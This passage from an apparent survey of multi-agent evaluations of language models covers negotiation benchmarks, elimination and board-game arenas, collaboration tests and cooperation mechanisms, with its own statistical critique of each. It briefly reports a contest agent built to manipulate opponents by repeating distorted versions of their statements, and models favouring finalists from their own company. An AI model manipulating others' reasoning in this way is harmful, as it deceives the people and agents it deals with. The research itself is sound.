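The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. The contest measured this indirectly, by ranking agents on their own returns, according to Smith and colleagues. Their general protocol instead scores an agent by the proportion of players using strategies that the designers class as jointly cooperative. The two measures agree only where the designers have ensured that cooperating raises an agent's own returns.

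In the strike game, workers cooperate by striking together, because enough strikers can force the boss to raise wages. The boss is also a character in the game, and higher wages come at the boss's expense. Whether a successful strike promotes social welfare therefore depends on whose gains count and by how much, which the designers have to decide.

Ranking agents by their own returns can also reward behaviour that few people would call cooperative. One team described the contest as zero-sum and wrote an agent that repeated altered versions of its opponents' statements to manipulate their reasoning. Other entrants said that Elo ratings sometimes conflicted with their idea of cooperation. Also reporting the background characters' returns, as Melting Pot does, would show whether an agent gained at their expense.

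### Concordia since the contest

Gemma 2 is now well out of date, as *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) cites an April 2026 model card for Gemma 4. Some later Concordia studies have used stronger models, but for other purposes. *ID-RAG* (2025) used GPT-4o and two smaller models to run five agents through a simulated election and test whether the agents kept a consistent identity. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) still used Gemma 2, and simulated psychology experiments instead of testing agents with unfamiliar counterparties.

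These studies don't show whether taehun_cgcal's approach would still win with a current model, or whether the scaffolds would make much difference. Smith and colleagues released the scenarios and the code for the entries, so other researchers could replace Gemma 2 and run the contest again without recruiting new teams. They would need to run it once with the new model playing only the focal agents and once with it playing every role. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether higher scores came from better agents or from more reasonable counterparties and a more reliable game master.

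## Negotiation against specified types of counterparty

In Concordia's haggling game, a merchant might earn little because it bargained badly or because the language model playing the other merchant behaved strangely, and the score doesn't show which. TERMS-Bench, a test of price negotiation from May 2026, removes this ambiguity by using a computer program as the counterparty. The tester knows all the program's rules and can see everything it keeps from the focal agent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, describe the test and report results for 13 language models. (They are a different team from the GLEE researchers.)

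A buyer and a seller have up to ten rounds to agree on a price. Each has a *reservation price*, the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept. If the buyer's reservation price is higher than the seller's, any price in between benefits both, and the difference is the *surplus* they can share. In each round, the focal agent writes a message and either makes an offer, accepts the counterparty's latest offer or ends the negotiation. Both sides get nothing if they don't reach a deal.

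The focal agent knows its own reservation price but not the counterparty's reservation price, urgency (a number from 0 to 1) or stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

### Tracing a failure to the focal agent

The program first decides whether to accept, walk away or make a counter-offer, and at what price. It then picks a tone and a bargaining posture, such as friendly and ready to compromise. Finally, a language model, GPT-5.2, puts the decision into words, but it cannot change the decision or the price. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) also separate binding offers from messages in their bargaining simulator, so that software can score the negotiations.

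Every focal agent plays the same 1,800 episodes, with the same reservation prices, urgency and stance in each, so a low score can't come from drawing harder counterparties than other agents did. The tester can also compare what an agent did with what was possible. In one episode, GPT-4o-mini was a seller with a reservation price of 30.9, and the buyer would pay up to 51.6, so any price in that range would have suited both sides. GPT-4o-mini asked for 90, refused to lower its price and ended the negotiation after a single counter-offer. Someone who saw only the conversation might have blamed a stingy buyer, but the tester knows the buyer's limit and that the program playing the buyer never walks away before the fifth round.

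The program responds to the focal agent's offers, so two agents can see different counter-offers in the same episode. To check how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues compared the program's average prices across the 13 models in one group of episodes, where the model was the seller and made the first offer. On a price range of 100 points, the standard deviation between models was 0.8 points in round 2 and 3.4 in round 4. It reached about 12 by round 9, when few negotiations remained and those tended to be hard.

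### One negotiation in numbers

In another episode, Claude Opus 4.6 was a seller with a reservation price of 49.6, and the buyer's was 82.6, leaving a surplus of 33.0. Claude asked for 88 in the first round and 83 in the second. Both prices were above the buyer's limit, so the program could not accept them. In round 4, Claude asked for 79 and the program accepted. Claude gained 79 − 49.6 = 29.4 points, or 89% of the surplus, and the buyer got the other 3.6.

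The program doesn't accept every price within its limit. It accepts with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*g*)), where

*g* = 6*d* + *u* − 2(1 − √(*k*/10)) + *h*

Here *d* is how far the offer is inside the program's limit, as a fraction of the allowed price range. The program's urgency is *u*, and *k* is the round. The last term, *h*, depends on how the focal agent has been conceding and on the program's stance.

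For Claude's offer of 79, *d* is 3.6/100 = 0.036. If the buyer's urgency was 0.5, the first three terms sum to 0.216 + 0.5 − 0.735 = −0.019, so a neutral buyer would accept about 49% of the time. Claude had been giving up only a few points a round, which the program counts as firm bargaining. Under the Candid family's settings, described below, a conciliatory buyer rewards firmness and would accept about 59% of the time, while an aggressive buyer penalises it and would accept about 37% of the time. An agent that can tell which kind of buyer it faces can therefore bargain better.

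If the program neither accepts nor walks away, it makes a counter-offer that moves part of the way from its previous offer towards its reservation price. With an urgency of 0.5 and a neutral stance, it moves 26% of the remaining distance if the focal agent hasn't conceded recently. For example, a buyer that last offered 60 and has a reservation price of 82.6 would next offer about 66, plus or minus random noise. From round 5, the program may walk away if the focal agent's offer is outside the program's limit.

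All these formulas depend on prices and rounds, not on what the focal agent writes, so an agent can't persuade this buyer to pay more. The test therefore doesn't measure persuasion, which Smith and colleagues found to be the main ability separating the best Concordia entries from the baseline.

### Six families in three regimes

The same program plays six *families* of counterparty, which differ only in their settings. The focal agent isn't told which one it has met.

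| Family | Reaction to the focal agent's recent concessions | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Weak | Reflect the program's stance |
| Taciturn | Weak | Always neutral |
| Expressive | Strong | Reflect the program's stance |
| Strategic | Strong | Always neutral |
| Stochastic | Moderate, with noisy prices | Only loosely related to stance |
| Adversarial | Very strong | Always tense and pressing |

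The first four families combine two dimensions. One is *economic reactivity*, or how strongly the program's decisions depend on the focal agent's recent offers rather than on the program's own hidden values. If an agent has been conceding 5 points a round, an aggressive counterparty with an urgency of 0.5 would move 11% of the way to its reservation price if it is Candid or Taciturn, 7% if it is Expressive or Strategic, and only 3% if it is Adversarial. The more reactive the family, the less an agent gets in return for quick concessions.

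The other dimension is *cue reliability*, or whether the messages reveal the program's stance. Candid and Taciturn counterparties follow the same pricing rules, so a consistent difference in an agent's scores with them should come from the messages. A difference between Candid and Expressive is harder to attribute to the messages because the random noise in prices also rises, from a standard deviation of 1 point to 3.

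The Stochastic and Adversarial counterparty families are stress tests that change several things at once. Stochastic counterparties have price noise of 8 points. In the Adversarial family, 80% of counterparties have an aggressive stance, compared with a third in the other families.

The test also has three *regimes*. In Overlap, at least one price benefits both sides. Urgency-shift keeps the same reservation prices but increases the counterparty's urgency, to see whether the focal agent takes advantage. In No-deal, the seller's reservation price is above the buyer's, so no price suits both.

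Each focal agent plays 100 episodes against each of the six families in each of the three regimes, for a total of 1,800. In each set of 100, it is the buyer in half the episodes and the seller in the other half, and it makes the first offer half the time in each role. The designers set the opponents' types in advance, whereas researchers using GLEE had to infer them from recorded play. The designers could add a seventh family by choosing new settings, but each agent would then have to play another 300 episodes.

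### Closing deals and earning surplus

The main score is *surplus efficiency*, the average share of the surplus that an agent earns when a deal is possible, counting a failed negotiation as zero. It is the product of two numbers:

surplus efficiency = agreement rate × average share of the surplus when there is a deal

Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% of the possible deals and earned 69.9% of the surplus in them, so its surplus efficiency is 0.993 × 0.699 = 0.694. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a ByteDance model, closed 99.9% of the possible deals but earned only 52.3% of the surplus in them, so its surplus efficiency is 0.999 × 0.523 = 0.522.

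| Agent | Agreement rate | Share of surplus when there is a deal | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| Simple program (30%) | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so ranking them by deals closed would hardly separate them. Their surplus efficiency ranged from 0.522 to 0.694. GLM-5.1 got the best terms but lost more deals than the other leading models. It closed every possible deal as a buyer and 90.2% as a seller.

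The simple program in the table moves 30% of the way to its reservation price with each offer. Two others move 10% and 1%. All three scored higher than GPT-4o-mini, which ended the negotiation itself in every episode where it missed a possible deal.

In the No-deal regime, the 13 models together made only one bad deal in 7,800 episodes. Avoiding bad deals is easy here because the program never agrees to a price beyond its own limit, so an agent only has to respect its own. Some models still failed to do so. GLM-5.1, for example, offered or accepted a price worse than its reservation price in 4% of No-deal episodes, though it never did so when a deal was possible.

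The No-deal negotiations test whether agents recognise that no deal is possible. GPT-4o-mini ended all of them, but it also ended nearly half of the negotiations where a deal was possible. Claude Opus 4.6 ended only 5.7% of its No-deal negotiations and usually continued until the program ended them. This doesn't lower its score because the main test has no penalty for extra rounds, but it would matter more to a company that pays for each round or has other suppliers to contact.

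### Do informative messages make models bargain worse?

The table below shows surplus efficiency with each family, averaged over the two regimes where a deal is possible.

| Agent | Candid | Taciturn | Expressive | Strategic | Stochastic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
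| Grok 4.20 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Simple program (10%) | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

To measure the effect of informative messages, Zhang and colleagues took each model's average with Candid and Expressive counterparties and subtracted its average with Taciturn and Strategic ones. The difference was negative for all 13 models, ranging from −0.009 for GPT-5.4 to −0.072 for GPT-5.5, and 9 of the 13 confidence intervals exclude zero. Models therefore earned less when they had information about the counterparty's stance, even though it should help them. The researchers attribute this to friendly messages, which lead models to concede too much, and to pressure, which makes their bargaining brittle.

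The simple programs' scores cast doubt on part of this result. These programs ignore messages, so the same subtraction should give about zero. It gives −0.002 for the program that moves 30%, but −0.039 for the one that moves 10% and −0.033 for the one that moves 1%. Something other than the messages must have made the Taciturn and Strategic episodes easier for these programs. It may have been luck, since each family had its own random draws of urgency and stance. All 13 models played those same episodes, so the same luck could have lowered all their results. Their 13 negative results are therefore much weaker evidence than 13 independent ones would be.

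The researchers also reran the Overlap regime without messages for three models, which provides some separate support. Surplus efficiency rose by 0.042 for Grok 4.20, 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.028 for GPT-4o-mini, although only Grok's interval excludes zero. Messages probably do reduce surplus efficiency slightly for some models, but the effect may be smaller than the main comparison suggests.

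### Bargaining styles

Zhang and colleagues sort the models into five styles, based on how their offers change, how much surplus they get and how often a deal closes on the model's own offer. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro "anchor and hold": they start with an ambitious price and concede slowly. Doubao and Grok 4.20 also start high but concede quickly. In Overlap episodes where the model was selling and made the first offer, Doubao finished in 2.1 rounds on average and GLM-5.1 in 5.0. GPT-5.4 is an "accepter" that often takes the counterparty's price, and GPT-4o-mini is a "refuser". The other five models fall in between.

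No model changed style from one family to another. Each model's typical spread across families was 0.43 times the spread between models for the share of surplus earned in a deal, and 0.12 times for the tendency to end a No-deal negotiation. The researchers conclude that each model has a stable bargaining style.

Much of this contrast comes from GPT-4o-mini, which behaves unlike the other twelve models. Without it, the standard deviation of the share of surplus is 0.058 between models and averages 0.047 across families. For the proportion of deals that close on the model's own offer, the two figures are about equal (0.043 and 0.045). Part of the spread across families is chance, since each family's figure is based on at most 200 deals, so models may still differ more, relative to the spread across families, than these figures show. The tendency to end hopeless negotiations is more clearly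 a trait of the model, since it varies more than three times as much between models as across families even without GPT-4o-mini.

Twelve of the 13 models also had a higher surplus efficiency as sellers than as buyers, and the gap was 0.111 for Claude Opus 4.7. Evaluations therefore need to report separate results for buyer and seller agents built on the same model.

### The gap to an optimal policy

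A tester who knows the program's rules can calculate how well an agent could have done against it. The calculation starts from the last round and works backwards. At each point, it assigns a probability to every combination of reservation price, urgency and stance that the counterparty might have, and it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each move. Accepting earns a known amount and ending the negotiation earns zero. The value of offering a price *p* is

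*V*(*p*) = Σₜ *b*(*t*) [*a* × *gain*(*p*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) × *W*]

The sum runs over the possible combinations *t*, and *b*(*t*) is the probability of each. For a given combination, *a* is the chance that the program accepts, *w* is the chance that it walks away if it doesn't accept, and *W* is the expected value of continuing. The *optimal policy* chooses the action with the highest value. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 77% and 76% of the optimal score, and GPT-4o-mini reached 22%.

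To find out why models fall short, the researchers compared four versions of the same negotiations.

1. The model plays normally.
2. The model also receives a summary of the correct probabilities for the counterparty's hidden values.
3. The model receives the hidden values themselves.
4. The optimal policy plays instead of the model.

The gap between the model and the optimal policy divides into three parts. The improvement from version 1 to version 2 is the *inference* part, from 2 to 3 the *uncertainty* part, and from 3 to 4 the *control* part.

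| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini did badly even when it knew the buyer's or seller's exact limit, so its main problem is how it uses information. Receiving the correct probabilities slightly lowered its earnings, which explains the −6%.

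The other rows need more careful interpretation. The −31% means Claude Opus 4.7 beat the "optimal" policy once the model knew the hidden values. This can happen because the policy works with a simplified grid of prices and types and, according to the paper's description, acts on probabilities, while the model in version 3 knows the true values. This advantage could offset mistakes in the model's bargaining, so a small control part doesn't prove that the model acts well on what it knows. The uncertainty part is also a poor guide to what a developer should fix, because it measures the value of facts that a real negotiator wouldn't have.

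A small inference part doesn't show that a model already understood its counterparty. Models reported their beliefs during the negotiations, and for the ten models with published figures, the stance they rated most likely was correct 39% to 46% of the time. Always guessing "aggressive" would be right about 41% of the time, because of the Adversarial family. Some counterparties reveal little about their stance, so even perfect reasoning would often be wrong. Better beliefs help only if the model changes its offers in response. Grok 4.20 had the lowest overall error in its beliefs but only middling surplus efficiency.

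### Amazon prices and harder episodes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the ranking depends on invented prices by running 11 of the models with prices based on the histories of 831 Amazon products. The focal agent also saw a description of the product and its usual price. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. Claude Opus 4.6 came first and GPT-4o-mini last in both, while GLM-5.1 fell from second to fifth.

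With the Amazon prices, an agent gains almost nothing by offering more than the counterparty's bare minimum, so its main task is to find that minimum. The median price range rose from 100 points to $1,694, but the median surplus was only $28.80. In a typical episode, the surplus was 1.3% of the range, compared with about 25% with the invented prices. The acceptance formula divides by this range, so an agent that gives the counterparty the entire surplus adds only 6 × 0.013, or about 0.08, to *g*. That raises a 50% chance of acceptance to 52%, compared with about 81% with the invented prices.

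The high correlation is good evidence that the ranking stays much the same after a large change in prices. It is no evidence of how real sellers of these products would bargain, because the same program still made the decisions.

The ranking was less stable on hard episodes. The researchers divided the episodes into five groups by difficulty, which rises when the surplus is small, the counterparty is aggressive or the focal agent is under more time pressure than the counterparty. The ranking in each of the four easier groups had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the overall ranking, but in the hardest group the correlation was 0.62. In that group, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from fifth to first, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first to fifth, and GLM-5.1 dropped seven places. For a company that usually negotiates over thin margins, the ranking in this group is more relevant than the overall ranking.

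### What the simulator assumes

Zhang and colleagues based the program on research into opening offers, concessions and deadlines, but they chose the strength of each reaction themselves rather than fitting it to records of people negotiating. For example, the program treats a concession smaller than 10% of the price range as firm bargaining, and real buyers may judge firmness quite differently. An agent that earns 70% of the surplus against this program would still need to be tested with people to find out whether the skill carries over.

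Negotiating over a single price also leaves out much of what negotiators do, such as trading a later delivery date for a lower price. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead uses realistic scenarios from an MBA negotiation course and reports that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students.

The main results come from one attempt at each episode. The researchers used each model's most predictable mode, so the confidence intervals reflect differences between episodes, not how much a model's result would change if it repeated the same one. They also sent requests through OpenRouter, which can pass them to different providers, and this may add variation. Newer models have since replaced several of the 13 tested, so the ranking is already partly out of date.

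Publishing the program's rules makes the results easy to check, and according to the TERMS-Bench website, anyone can reproduce an episode from its seed. But published rules also make the test easier to game. A developer could train a model against the program until the model played close to the optimal policy, much as PopRL trained on the same rock-paper-scissors bots that later tested it. Bergemann and colleagues already use their own simulator to both train and test models. Held-out families, or held-out settings for the existing ones, would reduce this risk.

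## Current language models as one another's counterparties

Testers can have current language models play one another instead of scripted negotiators, which don't get any harder as the models they face improve. When a stronger model joins the pool, competitive games get harder for all the others without anyone writing new tasks. The models also form alliances, break promises and make arguments that no designer had to think of in advance.

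The drawback is that every score depends on which models are in the pool. If a tester replaces half of the models with better ones, the remaining models will win less often even though they haven't changed. In cooperative games, the remaining models will score higher instead, because better partners make the task easier.

### An elimination game for 49 models

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game based on the television contest *Survivor*. Seven different models, drawn at random from a pool, play each game under anonymous names. In each of the first five rounds, every remaining player picks another for a private conversation, then argues publicly for staying in the game and votes in secret to remove one player. The last two players make final speeches, and the five eliminated players choose the winner.

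In one recorded game, a player noticed that two others had used almost the same phrase in their speeches and accused them of secretly working together. Three of the five remaining players, including both of the accused, voted to remove the accuser. The accused pair reached the final, and one won. Success in this game therefore depends on how other language models react to an argument, and people might react differently.

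Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings compare two players at a time, so Murphy uses the *Plackett–Luce model*, an extension of Bradley–Terry to larger groups. Each model *i* has a skill λᵢ, and its chance of winning is its share of the total skill in the game:

*P*(*i* wins) = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares this kind of model to drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back. The first ball drawn is the winner and the second is the runner-up, and stronger players are more likely to be drawn early. Agent Island uses only the first draw.

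After 999 games, GPT-5.5 had an estimated skill of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex with 2.86. Against six opponents with a skill of 1 each, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64/(5.64 + 6), or 48% of games. If GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-codex replaced two of those opponents, its chance of winning would fall to 5.64/(5.64 + 3.10 + 2.86 + 4), or 36%. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, while a player with a one-in-seven chance would win about 22.

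GPT-5.5 has a clear lead, but many of the lower positions are unclear. Each game counts as one win and six equal losses, even if one loser reached the final and another left in the first round. One model ranks 20th after losing the only game it played. With so little evidence, its estimate of 0.89 remains close to the method's starting value of 1.

### Votes for models from the same company

Murphy also found that, in finals between models from two different companies, a voter was 8.3 percentage points more likely to choose a finalist if it came from the voter's own company, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 11.8. The estimate was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 for Anthropic finalists. The estimates for Google and xAI were in between, but only OpenAI's is clearly above zero. The players had anonymous names, so voters may have preferred speeches that resembled their own.

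Suppose a final is evenly matched and the five voters decide independently. If one voter is 15.7 points more likely to choose the OpenAI finalist, that finalist's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 56%. With two such voters, it rises to about 62%. This preference can't easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-codex, since all three are OpenAI models. But it could have helped all three against models from other companies, especially since at least 11 of the 49 models in the pool were OpenAI's.

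This is a problem for the ratings because the Plackett–Luce model assumes that the ratio between two players' chances is the same whoever else is playing. GPT-5.5 should be about 1.8 times as likely to win as GPT-5.2 in any game that includes both. If voters favour their own company's models, the ratio between an OpenAI model's chances and an Anthropic model's will depend on the other five players. Murphy acknowledges that the scoring leaves out such effects.

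### When the pool changes

Murphy removed some models from the Agent Island pool during the study because they kept losing, cost too much or had unreliable providers, but left their earlier games in the results. Removing weak models makes later games harder. The ratings partly correct for this, because a win over strong players raises a model's rating more than a win over weak ones.

The correction works only if a model's skill stays the same and doesn't depend on who else is playing. Removing models for losing may also make their estimates slightly too low, because some will have been unlucky and have no further games in which to recover.

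Even a perfect correction would leave the ratings relative. Doubling every model's skill wouldn't change any predicted result, so a rise in one model's rating can't show whether the whole pool is improving. Murphy argues that the game is unlikely to become too easy, because a new model can always beat the current leader. If progress levels off, the leading models would trade wins, and it would be impossible to tell from the ranking whether they were all excellent or all mediocre.

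Opponents adapt from game to game, so Murphy also expects less contamination, where a model does well because test questions were in its training data. But the published records include every speech and vote explanation, and a later model could learn from them what tends to win votes.

To track progress over time, testers can play every new model against the same frozen versions of older models, or against programs that never change. They can report those results separately from the live ranking.

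### Twelve participants in ten board games

*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both current models and fixed programs as opponents. Eurogames are strategy board games, such as Carcassonne and Azul, in which players compete for shared pieces or spaces and can score in several ways. Players in this arena can't talk to one another, so it doesn't test persuasion.

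Each of the 12 participants pairs one of nine models with one of four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. They played 480 three-player matches, 48 in each of ten games. Every participant played each game 12 times, four times in each seat, so no participant had the best seat more often than another. A participant's score is the percentage of its opponents it finished ahead of, with a tie counting as half.

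The table shows five of the ten games. The last two rows are fixed programs.

| Participant | Azul | Carcassonne | 7 Wonders | Brass: Birmingham | Ark Nova | Average over ten games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol with OpenCode | 66.7 | 81.2 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max with Qwen Code | 79.2 | 91.7 | 41.7 | 54.2 | 37.5 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with DSH | 58.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 60.4 |
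| GPT-5.6-Terra with Codex | 33.3 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 79.2 | 75.0 | 50.2 |
| Search program (ISMCTS) | 75.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 8.3 | 44.6 |
| Random moves | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

A participant's overall average is a fairly good guide to how it will do in a new game. When the researchers ranked the participants on nine games, that ranking correctly predicted the order of 83.9% of pairs in the tenth. But some participants' results varied widely between games. Qwen3.8-Max with Qwen Code came first or tied for first in five games but finished behind most of its opponents in 7 Wonders and Ark Nova. GPT-5.6-Terra had a middling average of 50.2%, but was among the best at Brass and among the worst at Azul.

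Some of these differences are due to chance. With 12 matches per game, an average player's score in a game has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Terra averaged 75.0% in its three best games and 36.8% in three of its worst, a gap of 38 points. A player equally good at all ten games would still show a gap of about 25 points between its three best and three worst by luck. The researchers also split each game's matches into random halves and ranked the participants on each half. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.47 across games and was only 0.18 in Splendor.

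The harness may also affect the results. In a separate set of Splendor matches with the same starting positions, seats and opponents, Qwen3.8-Max scored 33.3% with OpenCode and 91.7% with Qwen Code. The researchers recommend repeating the comparison because it covered only six scenarios and the difference isn't statistically significant after correction for their four comparisons. Even so, it would be unsafe to treat a score from one harness as a property of the model.

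The 12 participants' scores in each game always average 50%, however well they play, so ranking the models against one another can't show whether they have improved as a group. The fixed programs help measure this. Each played 60 matches against pairs of language-model participants, with the same opponents, seats and starting positions for every program. The search program, which simulates many possible continuations before it moves, had a higher average score than five of the 12 language-model participants, although this comparison is approximate because the program and the participants faced different opponents. If the same program scored 20% against next year's participants, that would be evidence that language models had improved at these games.

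### Models that do well alone and worse together

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested whether models that can solve a problem alone can also solve it with a partner. They gave 32 models mazes on a six-by-six grid. In the paired version, each partner sees about half of the squares, and the two must agree on every move. They can communicate however they like for up to 50 turns. Another model, GPT-4.1, then reads the conversation and extracts the agreed route.

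A pair gets partial credit for the share of the route it completes. If the shortest route is eight steps and the pair stops two steps short of the exit, it scores (8 − 2)/8, or 0.75. The score is negative if the pair ends up farther from the exit than it started.

Half of the models solved nearly all the mazes when they worked alone with the full map. About a third of the models did significantly worse when given both half-maps instead, a condition that tested whether splitting the map was the main difficulty. Nearly all of them did worse still when they worked with a copy of themselves. GPT-4.1-mini, which could solve mazes alone, scored 0.39 with a copy and reached the exit in 1% of attempts. The best model, GPT-5, scored 0.99, so mazes of this size were too easy to measure its limits.

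Many failures began with a misunderstanding about the map. Two copies of Grok-3, for example, described squares by pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other the column. OpenAI's o3 avoided such confusion by starting with a labelled map, an explanation of its coordinates and a list of what it needed to know.

Which model speaks first has a large effect on the pair's score. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 together when o3 spoke first, but 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In the second case, o3 copied its partner's approach of discussing one step at a time. A single opening message from o3 also improved the results of two weaker models that then continued without it.

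The table shows the scores of four models with one another.

| Speaks first | Second: Grok-3-mini | Second: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second: Claude Sonnet 4 | Second: GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

When each of the four models is paired with a copy of itself, Claude Sonnet 4 scores lowest, at 0.48. But it is one of the best partners for Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they speak first. The two Claude copies sometimes kept asking each other to confirm a move they had already agreed on. In other attempts they split up to explore separately, which the scoring software couldn't track, so their score may understate how well they did.

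### Equal weights are an assumption

Giving every model in such a table the same weight assumes that an agent will meet each of them equally often. The weighting can determine which agent ranks higher, as with the hypothetical agents A and B.

Suppose a developer is choosing between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 for an agent that always speaks second. Averaging each model's column with equal weights gives 0.74 for Gemini and 0.71 for Claude, so the developer picks Gemini. If the developer leaves out each model's score when paired with a copy of itself, perhaps because the agent will only meet other companies' models, Gemini averages 0.73 and Claude 0.79.

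The choice between Claude and Gemini depends mainly on how often the agent will meet Claude Sonnet 4. Compared with Gemini, Claude scores 0.02 higher with Grok-3-mini, 0.10 higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.02 lower with GPT-4.1 and 0.20 lower with Claude Sonnet 4. If the other three are equally common, Gemini is better when Claude Sonnet 4 makes up more than about a seventh of the agent's partners. Most scores have margins of error of 0.04 to 0.08, so this threshold is uncertain.

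Equal weights also overcount clones, since a company that enters four versions of a model gets four times the weight of a company that enters one. Weighting models by usage would be better if the agent will meet them in proportion to their popularity. If nobody knows which models it will meet, the tester can report how the ranking changes under several plausible sets of weights, as Axelrod did.

### The same models under different rules

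Changing the rules can matter even more than changing the counterparty. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in every possible match-up across four games where each player can gain at the others' expense. It compared the basic games, played once, with versions that added one of four *mechanisms* to make cooperation worthwhile.

One of the games is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

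- *Repetition.* The players meet again with a fixed probability after each round. Suppose a player's partner will defect forever after a single defection. By defecting, the player gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if the players can expect at least one more round, which requires a probability of 1/2 or more.
- *Reputation.* Each player meets a new partner every round and can see how that partner has behaved with others.
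- *Mediation.* Players can let a mediator choose for them. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate if both players use it and defect otherwise. Using the mediator earns 2 points if the other player also uses it, while defecting earns 1. If the other player chooses its own move, using the mediator is the same as defecting. A player therefore never loses by using it.
- *Contracts.* Players can agree to payments that depend on what they do. Suppose anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that player 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns only 1.

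In the basic games, all six models consistently defected. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation. Repeating the games also increased cooperation, but this cooperation fell sharply when co-players varied. A model's cooperation rate under one set of rules is therefore a poor predictor of what it will do under another. The two Gemini 3 models did best overall.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran simulations in which more successful models became more common, as in Axelrod's ecological simulation. This kind of selection normally favours defection in one-off dilemmas, but it increased cooperation when the mechanisms were in place. This is some evidence that the mechanisms would keep working if developers chose models purely for their own gain.

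The models mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs, including when they cooperated. A developer who wants an agent to cooperate even when cooperating doesn't increase its own payoff would need further tests.

### Scoring reasons and messages

M3-Bench has 24 games at four levels of difficulty and scores actions, written reasoning and messages separately. In the easiest games, two players each make a single choice. The benchmark includes versions of the same games with and without communication, so a tester can see whether talking changes what a model does.

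Xie and colleagues tested 11 models and 50 people. At the hardest level, DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale scored highest of the models for reasoning (94.0) and lowest for communication (58.0), with 78.2 for its actions. GPT-5.1 scored between 83.7 and 86.2 on all three. A model like Speciale might do well in the Eurogame arena, where players can't talk, and badly in Agent Island, where success depends on persuading others.

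The reasoning scores need particular caution because Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, assigned them. It gave itself 84.7 at the hardest level, below the 92.0 it gave GPT-5 pro, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own answers. But it might still give higher scores to a style of explanation that some models use more than others. Having people regrade a sample would help check this.

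### Labelling opponents from recorded play

On a live platform such as GLEE, testers may not know what kinds of opponent their agent has met. Zhang and colleagues used rules to label the opponents in their recorded games, based on each opponent's offers, messages and decisions. The seven possible labels are collaborative, accommodating, assertive, competitive–hardline, aggressive–adversarial, coercive–pressure and manipulative. An opponent can have several labels in the same game, or none.

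In negotiation, the percentages for the seven labels add up to 107.7%, so some opponents must have had more than one label. In bargaining, they add up to only 31.9%, so at least 68% of opponents had no label, and the profiles describe the typical opponent poorly. The unlabeled opponents may have behaved in ways the rules don't cover, or the games may have been too short to give enough evidence.

The team also tested whether more information about an opponent helped an agent during play. It compared two versions of the agent, both designed for a profile that their automated opponents had already shown. Only one version could use further details about how the opponent was playing. That version scored 2.5 percentile points higher in bargaining, 1.9 in negotiation and 5.9 in persuasion, but all three intervals include zero, so the extra detail may have made no difference.

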